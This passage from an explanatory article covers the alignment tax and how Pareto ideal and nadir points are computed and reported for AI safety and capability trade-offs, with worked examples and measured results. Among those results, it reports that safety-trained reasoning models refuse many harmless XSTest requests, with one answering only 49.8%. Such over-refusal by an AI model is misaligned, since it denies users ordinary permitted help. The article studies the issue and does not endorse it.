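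Minimum scores can make the nadir less informative, however. If the developer could produce models at every gradation between R and Z, the least capable model on the remaining front would score exactly 45. The published nadir would then only repeat the developer's own rule, and readers would learn nothing new from it about the trade-off. Excluding H also hides the alignment tax, the capability lost when a developer makes a model safer, which outsiders might want to know. Moving from H to P gives up only 2 points of capability for 35 points of safety, but readers can't see this if the report leaves out H. Leaving out Z matters less, because most people already know that a useless model can be harmless.

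### A geometric model of the alignment tax

A developer would not have to search for the extremes if a formula described the whole front. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives such a formula from a few assumptions about how language models work. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. The main assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. In the simplest case, there is one direction for safety, $v$, and one for capability, $c$, both of length 1, with an angle $\alpha$ between them.

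Safety training shifts the representation by some amount $\delta$. The length of this shift cannot exceed a budget $B$, which stands for the penalty that developers often use to keep a model close to its original version. The safety gain and the change in capability are the parts of the shift that lie along the two directions:

$$\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c \cdot \delta.$$

For a given change in capability, the largest possible safety gain is

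$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

Any part of the shift outside the plane containing $v$ and $c$ uses up budget without affecting either objective, so the proof only needs to consider shifts within that plane. Fixing $\Delta_C$ fixes how far the shift goes along $c$, which contributes $\Delta_C\cos\alpha$ to safety. By Pythagoras's theorem, the shift can then go at most $\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$ at right angles to $c$. Going that far towards $v$ adds $\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$ to safety, which is the second term.

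The two-objective procedure then gives both points. Let the budget be 1, and let the shift use all of it at an angle $\varphi$ from $c$ in the direction of $v$. The gains are

$$\Delta_C = \cos\varphi, \qquad \Delta_S = \cos(\alpha - \varphi).$$

Capability is highest at $\varphi = 0$, where the gains are 1 for capability and $\cos\alpha$ for safety. Safety is highest at $\varphi = \alpha$, where the gains are $\cos\alpha$ for capability and 1 for safety. The ideal point is therefore (1, 1) and the nadir point is $(\cos\alpha, \cos\alpha)$. Between these two angles, one gain rises as the other falls, so every shift is Pareto-optimal. Beyond $\varphi = \alpha$, both gains fall. Young states the formula for every $\Delta_C$ from $-B$ to $B$, but only values from $B\cos\alpha$ to $B$ give points on the front.

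Halfway between the extremes, at $\varphi = \alpha/2$, both gains equal $\cos(\alpha/2)$. This is the largest gain both objectives can reach at once, because turning the shift either way lowers one of the two. Choosing the point of equal gain is one possible rule for a compromise. Young derives the value for two safety goals with capability held fixed, which leads to the same equation.

| Angle between safety and capability | Ideal point | Nadir point | Best equal gain |
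|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.87 |
| 90° | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.71 |
| 120° | (1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |

At 60°, even the shift that maximizes safety raises capability by 0.5. At 90° it leaves capability unchanged, and at 120° it lowers capability by 0.5. Maximizing safety therefore lowers capability below the original model's only when the angle exceeds 90°. The sign of the nadir identifies which case applies, but Young's summary figure, the tax rate, does not, because it is $\cos^2\alpha$, which equals 0.25 at both 60° and 120°.

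The paper's description of the extreme cases does not fit its formula well. It calls the trade-off at $\alpha = 0$ "linear and unavoidable", but the formula then reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$. Both objectives therefore reach their maximum together, and the ideal and nadir points coincide at (1, 1). The description would suit an angle of 180°, where every gain in safety reduces capability by the same amount. Young may have had dangerous capabilities in mind, since the paper also discusses removing a danger by removing the skill behind it. Making the model safer would then mean moving away from the shared direction, which amounts to an angle of 180°. At 90° the two objectives still compete for the budget, and a shift that achieves the full gain in safety adds no capability, although the paper says that the trade-off vanishes there.

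Young does not test the theory on actual models. Young lists earlier findings that fit it, but does not count them as evidence because they would fit any theory in which the trade-off varies smoothly with an angle. Young proposes measuring the directions before safety training, then checking whether the skills that overlap most with safety suffer most. Young also predicts that larger models will have less accidental overlap, so the tax on arithmetic or translation should shrink with scale, while the tax on persuasive writing or chemistry should level off above zero.

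Some evidence suggests that the angle will be difficult to measure. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions specific to safety in five small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They took the main directions in which safety training had changed each model's weights (its learned numbers). Further training along those directions made the models better at mathematics when the training data was useful and more harmful when it was harmful. In another experiment, they trained models on data that was one-fifth harmful, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the supposed safety directions. This reduced harmfulness and mathematical ability together. The results do not refute Young's model, which allows safety and capability to overlap and concerns representations more than weights. But Ponkshe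 and colleagues also found no separate region for safety in the representations they examined, which is a reason to doubt that a single distinct direction can represent safety.

Even if the assumptions hold, the formula applies only to small changes from the original model and to average behaviour. It doesn't cover attackers who search for the inputs on which a model behaves worst. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a developer that chose the wrong safety measure could still compute an exact front for that measure.

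### Two fronts with the same two points

In Young's model, the two points determine the angle, and the angle determines the entire curve. For example, with a budget of 1, a nadir of (0.5, 0.5) means that the angle is 60°. Real candidates may not lie on such a curve, so in general the two points establish only the rectangle that contains the front and the two models at its corners.

Suppose the developer never produced Q, and its only intermediate model was Q′, with scores of (70, 45). P, Q′ and R are all Pareto-optimal. P is still the most capable and R the safest, so the ideal point is still (90, 95) and the nadir point is still (50, 40). But choosing the intermediate model over P, which lowers capability by 20 points, now raises safety by only 5 points instead of 40.

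No developer with a constant rate of exchange would choose Q′, because preferring it to P requires valuing a point of safety at 4 or more points of capability, and preferring it to R requires valuing it at 0.4 or less. Q was the best choice for any developer with a rate between 0.5 and about 1.3. The two fronts have the same ideal and nadir points, even though only the front with Q offers a sensible compromise.

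The difference matters most if the developer releases P. A reader who knows P's scores and the ideal and nadir points can work out R's scores. If the developer trades capability for safety at a constant rate, the reader can also infer that it values a point of safety at no more than 40/55, or about 0.73, points of capability. The published figures would be the same whether Q or only Q′ was available. If Q was available, the limit is 0.5, and the developer turned down 40 points of safety to keep 20 of capability. If only Q′ was available, it turned down 5 points of safety to keep the same 20 of capability, which far more people would find reasonable.

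## Why the nadir is hard to find with three or more objectives

With two objectives, the most capable model on the front is also the least safe, so the most capable and the safest models together determine both the ideal and nadir points. With three objectives, the model with the lowest honesty score on the front may be neither the most capable nor the most resistant to misuse. A developer that looks only at the best model for each objective would then miss it.

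### A model that is best at nothing

Suppose a developer has six new models and scores them on capability, resistance to misuse and honesty. The scores are invented.

| Model | Capability | Misuse resistance | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| G | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| K | 88 | 88 | 70 |

No model dominates another, so all six are on the front. A is best on capability, B on misuse resistance and D on honesty, so their three rows make up the payoff table. The lowest number in each column is 60, so the nadir estimate is (60, 60, 60). The table also correctly gives the ideal point, (100, 100, 100).

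The nadir estimate is wrong because the payoff table leaves out E, which is not the best model on any objective. E scores only 20 on honesty, but no other model dominates it. A is the only model that is more capable, and it scores 30 points lower than E on misuse resistance. B is the only one that resists misuse better, and it scores 30 points lower than E on capability. The true nadir is therefore (60, 60, 20).

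If the developer released K, the payoff table would put it 25% of the way from nadir to ideal on honesty, when the true figure is 62.5%. The error here makes the release look worse than it is. The public might also want to know that pursuing the other two objectives can push honesty down to 20 on the front, but the published range would suggest that it never falls below 60.

Anyone who has the scores of all six models can avoid the error by comparing the 15 pairs, crossing out any model that another dominates, and taking the lowest remaining score in each column. This works for any list of tested models. But the feasible set also includes models the developer never built, which nobody can compare pair by pair. The algorithms for finding the nadir are meant for feasible sets too large to list.

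### Errors in both directions

Researchers have estimated the nadir from payoff tables since 1971. Isermann and Steuer (1987) found in *Computational experience concerning payoff tables and minimum criterion values* that these estimates are often poor even for linear problems, in which every objective and constraint is a weighted sum of the variables. Their main example has seven variables and four objectives, on which higher scores are better. The feasible region has 25 Pareto-optimal corners, and each objective's worst score on the front occurs at one of them because the problem is linear.

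| Objective | Best score | Nadir from payoff table | Nadir after breaking ties | True nadir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.17 | −25.50 | 6.67 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 44.25 | −12.75 | −12.75 | −35.15 |
| 3 | 25.50 | −25.50 | −25.50 | −28.70 |
| 4 | 59.60 | 0.00 | 1.62 | −4.27 |

The payoff table's nadir estimate for the first objective is 29 points too low because two of the four searches ended in ties and returned dominated options, which can also happen with two objectives. Its estimates for the other three objectives are too high because the table misses Pareto-optimal corners with lower values, just as it missed E.

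Breaking the ties removes the dominated rows, but the method still fails because all four estimates are then too high. After this correction, 12 of the 25 corners have a score below one of the estimates, up from 6.

Isermann and Steuer then generated random linear problems, ten for each setting, and compared the payoff tables with the true values.

| Objectives | Ranges that were wrong | Average share of the range missed | Average number of Pareto-optimal corners | Corners below the estimates |
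|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 4% | 19 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 74% | 16% | 105 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 83% | 12% | 223 | 16.1 |

The typical error was small with three objectives but grew quickly as the number of objectives increased. In the problems with five or seven objectives, the worst estimate in each missed about a third of the range on average. For comparison, the payoff table for the six models misses half the range in honesty.

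Isermann and Steuer also enlarged the problems while keeping four objectives. As the number of variables rose from 8 to 24, the share of wrong ranges rose from 48% to 88%, while the share of corners that lay below an estimate, and so could reveal the mistake, fell from 18% to 2.5%. A developer that checked its payoff table against a handful of other good models could therefore easily conclude that the table was correct when it wasn't.

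### Searching among Pareto-optimal options only

The problem's constraints define the feasible set $X$, and the ideal point is a maximum over that set. The nadir is a minimum over the Pareto-optimal set $P^*$, which the constraints do not describe directly. Checking whether an option belongs to $P^*$ is itself an optimization problem, so searching for the nadir requires solving one at each step.

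The shape of the Pareto-optimal set also makes the nadir hard to find. Suppose the developer could blend A and B, which are both Pareto-optimal, into a model with the average of their scores, (80, 80, 60). G and K would each dominate the blend. The set can thus bend or have gaps, even in linear problems, and a search that moves along it toward lower scores on one objective may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest score in the set.

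Isermann and Steuer's own method has to deal with such a dip. It relies on the fact that in a linear problem, a path of Pareto-optimal edges connects any two Pareto-optimal corners. For the first objective in their example, the method starts at the corner where the score is 6.67 and follows an edge down to 3.60. No Pareto-optimal edge leads down from there, so the method checks every other place on the front where the score is 3.60, finds an edge that leads down, and reaches 3.50. No further edge goes lower, so 3.50 is the true nadir value. The method is exact, but Isermann and Steuer call it "not especially economical".

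Domínguez-Ríos, Chicano and Alba (2024) note in *Effective anytime algorithm for multiobjective combinatorial optimization problems* that computing the nadir is NP-hard for problems with discrete choices, which means that no known method runs in a manageable time on every large problem. They exclude from their comparison any algorithm that starts by computing the nadir, because that step can be slow.

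### Leaving out one objective at a time

Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl reduce a problem with three objectives to three problems with two. They leave out each objective in turn and find every option that is Pareto-optimal on the remaining two. They then fill in the missing scores, discard any option that another dominates on all three objectives, and take the lowest remaining score on each objective. The subproblems give these results for the six models:

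| Objective left out | Models that are Pareto-optimal on the other two |
|---|---|
| Capability | B, D, G, K |
| Misuse resistance | A, D, G, K |
| Honesty | A, B, E |

E appears when honesty is left out because it is a good all-round model on the remaining objectives. The lowest scores among the models in the table are (60, 60, 20), which is the true nadir.

The method works because the least honest model on the full front must also be Pareto-optimal in the subproblem without honesty. If a model on the full front is not Pareto-optimal in that subproblem, some other model is at least as good on both capability and misuse resistance, and better on at least one of them. That other model must be less honest, or it would dominate the first across all three objectives. So the first model cannot be the least honest on the front. The same argument applies to the other two objectives.

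Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl illustrate the difference with the problem of connecting all the points of a small network by links that each have three kinds of cost. Eight solutions are Pareto-optimal, and the highest costs among them, which form the nadir, are 11, 8 and 7. A payoff table gives either 11, 7 and 7 or 7, 7 and 7, depending on which of two tied solutions the search returns. Breaking ties in every possible order still misses the 8. In a second network with nine Pareto-optimal solutions, their method finds seven, which is enough to determine the exact nadir.

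The guarantee requires a method that finds all the Pareto-optimal options of each two-objective subproblem. With four objectives, the subproblems have three objectives each, and Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl point out that few algorithms can solve those completely. The guarantee also fails if the solver is approximate. Deb and Miettinen describe an earlier test in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm on the two-objective subproblems of a linear problem with only three variables. After 360,000 evaluations of candidate solutions, the estimated nadir for one objective was still −4.36, while the true value was −3.64.

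### Following the front downhill

Korhonen, Salo and Steuer (1997) gave up the guarantee for a simpler search. Their method, in *A Heuristic for Estimating Nadir Criterion Values in Multiple Objective Linear Programming*, also moves along the front of a linear problem, but it uses reference directions, which are directions of change in the scores. At each step it picks the direction that lowers the chosen objective the most, until none lowers it further. It then adds a constraint, called a cutting plane, that excludes part of the problem, and looks for a direction that leads lower. If it finds none, it reports the lowest score so far.

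Korhonen and colleagues report much better estimates of the nadir than payoff tables give. Their method is still a heuristic, meaning it usually works but hasn't been proven to. It can stop too early, and the user can't tell from the result whether it did.

### Evolutionary search for the extremes

Both of these downhill methods work only on linear problems. Evolutionary algorithms need only a way to score each candidate, which is closer to a developer's situation. The obvious way to use them is to cover the whole front with candidates and take the worst score on each objective. This requires exponentially more candidates as the number of objectives grows, and most of the effort goes into middling solutions that don't affect the nadir.

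Deb and Miettinen therefore concentrate the search on the extremes. Their algorithm produces new candidates by combining and mutating old ones, and favours those that no other candidate dominates. It sorts these by each objective and gives priority to both ends of each ranking. It keeps the best as well as the worst because a candidate with an excellent score can dominate a false extreme and so rule it out.

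The algorithm then refines each of the worst candidates with a two-level local search. The inner level finds the Pareto-optimal option that best fits a target, such as (90, 90, 20). The outer level adjusts the target to make that option's score on the objective in question as bad as possible. The resulting scores make up the nadir estimate.

On the linear problem with three variables, this procedure found the exact nadir after 6,904 evaluations, about 2% of the number the subproblem approach used to reach its inexact estimate of −4.36. On a problem with four objectives, it needed 13,037 evaluations, while the subproblem approach used 120,000 and came close but was not exact. The local search mattered on a third, nonlinear problem, where it replaced one of the evolutionary stage's extremes, which was not Pareto-optimal, with the correct one. Deb and colleagues later built the local search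 into the evolutionary stage and tested the combination on eight problems. Ten runs on each problem, from different starting populations, all gave similar results.

Consistent results are encouraging but don't prove that the nadir is right, since ten runs can all miss the same remote part of the Pareto front. Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl had already proved their algorithm correct for three or more objectives when Deb and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no provable algorithm existed, even for linear problems.

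For an AI developer, the number of evaluations is a bigger obstacle than the missing proof. An evaluation in these test problems means putting three numbers into a formula, but a developer may have to train a model and run every safety test on it. No company could do that 6,904 times for one line of a report.

### Exact boundary decomposition

*Boundary Decomposition for Finding Nadir Objective Vector in Multi-Objective Discrete Optimization* (Zheng and Wang, 2025) presents a faster exact method for problems with discrete choices and any number of objectives. Zheng and Wang call Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl's method "exceedingly computationally inefficient" because it has to find whole fronts. Their method solves a series of single-objective problems.

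To find the nadir for objective $i$, the method gives that objective a weight of zero and looks for the option that comes closest to the ideal on the others. Let $s_j(x)$ be the shortfall of option $x$ from the ideal on objective $j$. With higher scores better, each subproblem is

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{j \ne i} \; w_j \left( (1-\alpha)\, s_j(x) + \frac{\alpha}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k(x) \right),$$

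where the $w_j$ are weights and $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The last term adds a little of the average shortfall on all the objectives, including objective $i$. This prevents the subproblem from returning a dominated option.

Suppose the developer wants to find the lowest honesty score on the front. With equal weights and $\alpha$ close to zero, each model's result is its larger shortfall on capability or misuse resistance. The result is 10 for E, 12 for K, 20 for G and 40 for A, B and D, so the subproblem selects E. If capability weighs ten times as much as misuse resistance, A's result is still 40 while E's rises to 100 and K's to 120, so the subproblem selects A. With the weights reversed, it selects B. An outer search tries different weights and keeps the selected model with the lowest honesty score, which is E with 20.

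The outer search must also establish that no other weights would lead to a model less honest than E. Zheng and Wang treat the possible scores on the other objectives as a space and divide it into rectangles. Each solution rules out some of this space. For each remaining rectangle, the algorithm uses an exact solver to check whether any feasible option inside has a worse score on the chosen objective than the worst found so far. If none does, it discards the rectangle. The search for that objective ends when no rectangles are left. Zheng and Wang prove that the search ends after a finite number of steps if the front is finite, and that the result is the exact nadir if $\alpha$ is small enough.

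The tests of the new method used 720 randomly generated instances of four kinds of problem, such as packing a knapsack and finding the shortest path through a network, with three to five objectives. Each algorithm had an hour per objective. The new method ran out of time on 3 of the 720 instances, while the strongest of the three older exact methods ran out of time on 141.

Adding objectives still increases running time sharply. In problems of the same size, going from four objectives to five multiplied the median running time by 6.5 to 31. For a knapsack problem with 50 items, the median rose from 37 seconds to about nine minutes. A developer that reports capability along with separate scores for cyberattacks, biological weapons, honesty, manipulation and sabotage has at least six objectives.

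### How 0.1 points can move the nadir by 55

Even a developer that can compute the nadir exactly might not want to publish it. Suppose the developer has one more model, F, with scores of (100.1, 5, 60). F scores 0.1 points higher than A on capability and 55 points lower on misuse resistance, so hardly anyone would choose it over A. But F is the most capable model, so nothing dominates it, and the nadir for misuse resistance falls from 60 to 5.

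With F on the front, every other model looks better. A used to have the lowest misuse resistance on the front, which put it at 0% of the way from nadir to ideal. It is now at (60 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 58%, and K rises from 70% to 87%. Failed training runs don't affect the nadir because other models dominate them, but no model dominates F. A developer that wanted a flattering baseline could look for a model that gains a little capability by giving up nearly all of its resistance to misuse.

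Measurement noise can also make the nadir jump. If F scored 99.9 on capability instead of 100.1, A would dominate it and the nadir would return to 60. A change of 0.2 points in one score, which noise alone can easily produce, therefore moves the nadir by 55 points on another objective. The ideal point is far more stable, since the same change moves it by only 0.1. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization with a Focus on the Central Part* (2018) identifies two ways a new option can change the nadir. It can go beyond the current extreme, as F does, or it can dominate the current extreme and so remove it from the front.

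Models like F can also lead search algorithms to report the wrong nadir. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (Zheng, Deng and Wang, 2025) studies dominance-resistant solutions, which do very well on some objectives and terribly on others. These are not Pareto-optimal, but so few options dominate them that an algorithm may never find one that does. The version of F with 99.9 points of capability is an example, since A is the only one of the developer's models that dominates it. An algorithm that had not found A would keep this version of F and report a nadir of 5.

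Throwing out suspicious extremes is also risky, because some of them are genuine. In *Boundary Decomposition for Nadir Objective Vector Estimation* (2024), Zheng and Wang tested ten variants of existing heuristics on 225 points from a known front with three objectives, where lower scores were better. The true nadir was (1, 1, 1.5). One of the points scored 1.5 on the third objective, so taking the worst score on each objective would have given the right answer. But each heuristic first selected the points it treated as extreme, and all ten missed that one, estimating the third value at between 1 and 1.39. Like E, that point was not the best on any objective.

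### A limit on bad bargains

Zheng and Wang's method can exclude models like F on a stated principle. It relies on proper Pareto optimality, a stricter standard than Pareto optimality that Arthur Geoffrion defined in 1968. A Pareto-optimal option $x^*$ is properly Pareto-optimal if there is a finite number $M$ with the following property. Whenever another option $x$ is better than $x^*$ on some objective $i$, it is worse on some objective $j$ such that

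$$\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x^*)}{f_j(x^*) - f_j(x)} \le M.$$

The numerator is what a developer would gain by switching from $x^*$ to $x$, and the denominator is what it would lose. A large $M$ means that a developer who keeps $x^*$ gives up a large gain to avoid a small loss. On a continuous front this ratio can grow without limit, and the options where it does are improper. In a finite list every Pareto-optimal model has a finite $M$, but a larger $M$ still means a worse trade-off.

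Switching from F to A gains 55 points of misuse resistance and loses 0.1 points of capability, so F's $M$ is 55/0.1, or 550. Switching from E to K gains 50 points of honesty and loses 2 points on each of the other objectives, so E's $M$ is 25. The other five models each have an $M$ below 2.5.

A trade-off bound, which Zheng and Wang write as $\mu$, is the largest loss on one objective that a decision-maker will accept for a one-unit gain on another. Models with an $M$ above the bound are excluded, so the nadir depends on the bound.

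| Trade-off bound | Models that drop out | Nadir point |
|---|---|---|
| 550 or more | none | (60, 5, 20) |
| From 25 to just under 550 | F | (60, 60, 20) |
| From 2.5 to just under 25 | E and F | (60, 60, 60) |

Zheng and Wang build the bound into their algorithm through the number $\alpha$ in the subproblem, which they set to

$$\alpha = \frac{m}{(m-1)\mu + m}.$$

A low bound means a larger $\alpha$, so the average shortfall on all the objectives counts for more. With three objectives and a bound of 10, $\alpha$ is about 0.13. In the subproblem for honesty with equal weights, E's result is 13.0 and K's is 12.8, so the method selects K. E's poor honesty now counts against it even in the search for the lowest honesty score. The method doesn't select E with any other weights either, and the reported nadir for honesty is 60.

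The formula sets a stricter test for elimination than the table does. With this $\alpha$, one model eliminates another only if its total net gain across all objectives is at least $(m-1)\mu$ times its largest single loss. Going from F to A brings a total net gain of 54.9 and a largest loss of 0.1, so A eliminates F only when $54.9 \ge 2\mu \times 0.1$, which means a bound of at most about 274. E is eliminated at a bound of 11.5 or less. Zheng and Wang's 2024 paper presents the formula as an exact test of whether a model is within the bound, but F passes it at a bound of 400 despite having an $M$ of 550. The formula does guarantee that no model within the bound is eliminated.

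The bound also depends on the units. Zheng and Wang rescale every objective before applying the bound, so that the best feasible score becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1. On that scale F's ratio is about 232 instead of 550, and it would change again if the developer added a failed training run with a very low score. A developer publishing a bound would do better to state it in raw test points.

To choose a bound, the developer has to state part of the preference it said it did not have. A bound of 100 means it would never give up more than 100 points on any objective for one point on another, so any constant rate of exchange between two objectives must lie between 0.01 and 100. That range is wide enough that even a developer whose executives disagree strongly could probably accept it, and the bound still excludes F.

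A bound of 20 is harder to justify as common sense. It removes E on the grounds that two extra points of capability and two of misuse resistance cannot be worth 50 points of honesty. Most people would probably agree, but this is the developer's judgement about the value of honesty, and it moves the published nadir from 20 to 60. When Zheng and Wang varied the bound between 1 and 100 on a standard test problem, lower bounds likewise brought the estimated nadir closer to the ideal point. In the extreme, a developer could leave nearly the whole trade-off out of its report by declaring most of it unacceptable.

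Zheng and Wang also warn that a leaked nadir could expose information about the problem and the user's preferences. A company that wants to keep its rate of exchange private therefore has a reason to publish the nadir without any bound. But readers need the bound to tell whether a nadir of 60 for honesty means that no model on the front was less honest or that the developer excluded the models that were.

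### Why the guarantees do not cover trained models

All the exact methods assume a solver that finds the true optimum of each subproblem. Such solvers exist for knapsacks and networks. They can prove, without trying every selection of items, that none beats the one they found, because a formula they can analyse gives the value of each selection. Zheng and Wang's method needs such a proof whenever it discards a rectangle, to show that no feasible option inside is worse than the worst one found so far.

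Nobody can answer that question for language models, because no known formula gives a model's honesty score as a function of its training data, reward signals and length of training. A developer has to train the model and test it. If twenty training runs fail to produce a Pareto-optimal model with an honesty score below 20, the twenty-first might still produce one. Training can't replace the proof either, because it improves a model step by step without showing whether a different recipe would have done better on every objective. Zheng and Wang acknowledge in their 2024 paper that exact solvers are often unavailable even for ordinary nonlinear problems with continuous variables, and that exact methods can solve only small problems in a reasonable time.

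That paper replaces the exact solver with evolutionary algorithms, so the method needs only each candidate's scores. Its average error was below 5% of the front's range on 26 of 28 test instances. The true fronts of the other two are unknown, so part of the error may come from the reference values. One of the two rival algorithms did much worse. On one three-objective problem, its average error was more than twice the range because it kept dominance-resistant solutions.

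These are good results for a method without an exact solver, but each run used between 180,000 and 480,000 evaluations. When researchers can run only a few evaluations, they often fit a statistical model to the scores they have and use it to predict the rest. A developer could similarly try to predict the scores of models it never trained. *Budgeted Multi-Objective Optimization* warns that this approach works poorly for estimating the nadir. The algorithm it describes looks for balanced solutions in the middle of the front, so its predictions may be inaccurate at the edges, which determine the nadir. A developer that mostly trains models it might release would have the same problem.

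An incomplete search can also make the reported nadir too high or too low. If the developer never finds E, it reports a nadir of 60 for honesty when the true value is 20. If it finds the version of F with 99.9 points of capability but not A, it reports 5 for misuse resistance when the true value is 60. A more thorough search can only raise the ideal point, measurement noise aside, because any score that a tested model has reached is attainable. The developer can therefore describe its ideal point as "at least this high", but an incomplete search does not show whether its reported nadir is too high or too low.

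## Measured trade-offs between safety and capability in language models

Researchers have tested small groups of related models on both safety and capability, though nobody can search every model that a developer could have trained. Within such a group, comparing the models in pairs is enough to find the ideal and nadir points. The points computed below describe only the configurations in each study, and one more training run could change any of them. Most of the studies use open models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

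### Early measurements

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) recounts that this training lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks, and that mixing in updates on the original training text greatly reduced the drop. Anthropic researchers then found that similar training made models with fewer than about ten billion parameters worse at tasks given without worked examples, but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at them.

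In 2024, Lin and colleagues treated the alignment tax as a form of forgetting and averaged a model's weights from before and after training. Each mix, such as 30% old weights and 70% new, produces a different model, so one training run gives a curve of trade-offs.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In 2025, Huang and colleagues found that safety training can badly damage these models' ability to reason, and called the loss the safety tax. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, measured it on s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with seven billion parameters. They trained copies of the model on three sets of about 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal teaches the model to think briefly and then refuse, STAR-1 teaches it to reason from written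 policies, and R1-ACT teaches it to assess the harm in a request first.

Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from the examples' style, because other models had written them. They had s1.1-7B rewrite each example in its own style, then trained further copies of it on the rewritten sets. They kept the original example when the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or when the model commented on the task instead of doing it.

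The reasoning score below is the average on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The safety score is the average share of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests, some of them disguised to get around a model's safeguards.

| Training examples | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
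| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 |

The ideal point of these seven models is (57.8, 99.5) and the nadir point is (18.5, 38.3). Both points would be the same if Xie and colleagues had not tried rewriting, because the untrained model and the original DirectRefusal model are the two extremes. Rewriting DirectRefusal raises reasoning by 30.2 points and lowers safety by 3.2 points, which most developers would consider an excellent trade-off. This is a real example of two fronts that have the same ideal and nadir points but offer very different compromises.

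Xie and colleagues also trained a model on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples with QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. This model scored 59.2 on reasoning and 98.7 on safety, better than the untrained model on both. It dominates every model in the table except the original DirectRefusal one. Adding it to the comparison moves the ideal point to (59.2, 99.5) and the nadir point to (18.5, 98.7), and shrinks the range of safety scores on the front from 61.2 points to 0.8.

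The nadir for reasoning stays at 18.5 only because the original DirectRefusal model gave 4 unsafe answers to the 663 harmful requests and the QLoRA model gave 8. The DirectRefusal model gives up 40.7 points of reasoning for 0.8 points of safety, the kind of trade that a trade-off bound rules out. With a bound of 50, only the QLoRA model would remain on the front, so the ideal and nadir points would coincide.

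This result should be treated with caution, partly because it rests on one training run. The same method with the original examples changed none of the three safety scores, which is odd because ordinary training on those examples removed nearly all the unsafe answers. The table also omits unnecessary refusals as an objective. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that can sound dangerous, the untrained model refused none. It answered only 49.8% after training on DirectRefusal and 81.2% after training on R1-ACT, which includes harmless examples. Xie and colleagues give no XSTest figure for the QLoRA model. If it refuses any of these requests, the untrained model returns to the front as the best on that objective, and the nadir for safety drops back to 38.3.

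Accuracy also depended on the amount of training, falling from 56.6% with 100 original DirectRefusal examples to 16.4% with 600. With the total held at 600, rewriting all of the examples instead of none raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The two experiments gave different accuracies for 600 original examples (16.4% and 29.0%), so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Ten examples were enough to raise safety from 38.3 to between 88 and 98, depending on the set, which suggests that much of the later training weakened reasoning while adding little safety.

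### Training methods that protect other skills

Several groups have tried to stop safety training from disturbing unrelated skills. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this layer by layer. A layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, $W$. Niu and colleagues run 1,000 general examples from common sense, mathematics and programming through the model and collect each layer's inputs in a matrix $K$. If safety training changes the weights by $\Delta$ and $\Delta K = 0$, then

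$$(W + \Delta)K = WK,$$

so the layer still gives the same output for those inputs. Their method, NSPO, removes from each safety update the part that would break this condition. The condition rarely holds exactly in practice, so they settle for directions in which the general inputs hardly vary. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only inputs that resemble the examples. Using 2,000 examples instead of 500 preserved more capability and made the model less safe, which means that this setting itself moves the model along a trade-off.

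Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with other published methods on seven capability and seven safety benchmarks. The table gives simple averages of their results for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Resistance is the percentage of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer.

| Training method | Capability | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 89.3 |
| MoCAN | 59.3 | 88.8 |
| BFPO | 59.1 | 92.0 |
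| NSPO | 59.1 | 96.8 |
| W-DOOR | 42.5 | 96.2 |
| SafeRLHF | 44.3 | 82.3 |

NSPO and W-DOOR made the model about equally resistant, but W-DOOR lowered capability by 16.4 points while NSPO did not lower it at all. Anyone who had tried only W-DOOR would have concluded that safety requires a large loss of capability. Only MoCAN, BFPO and NSPO are on the Pareto front, which has an ideal point of (59.3, 96.8) and a nadir point of (59.1, 88.8). The nadir point does not reflect W-DOOR's loss because NSPO dominates W-DOOR.

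Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect directions of training instead of outputs. A gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises an error measure fastest. They compute gradients for small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness examples and remove from each safety gradient $g$ whatever lies along them:

$$\tilde g = g - UU^{\top}g,$$

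where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference gradients. A small enough step along $\tilde g$ improves safety and leaves the helpfulness and truthfulness errors almost unchanged. As the weights move, the protected directions go out of date, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every few steps.

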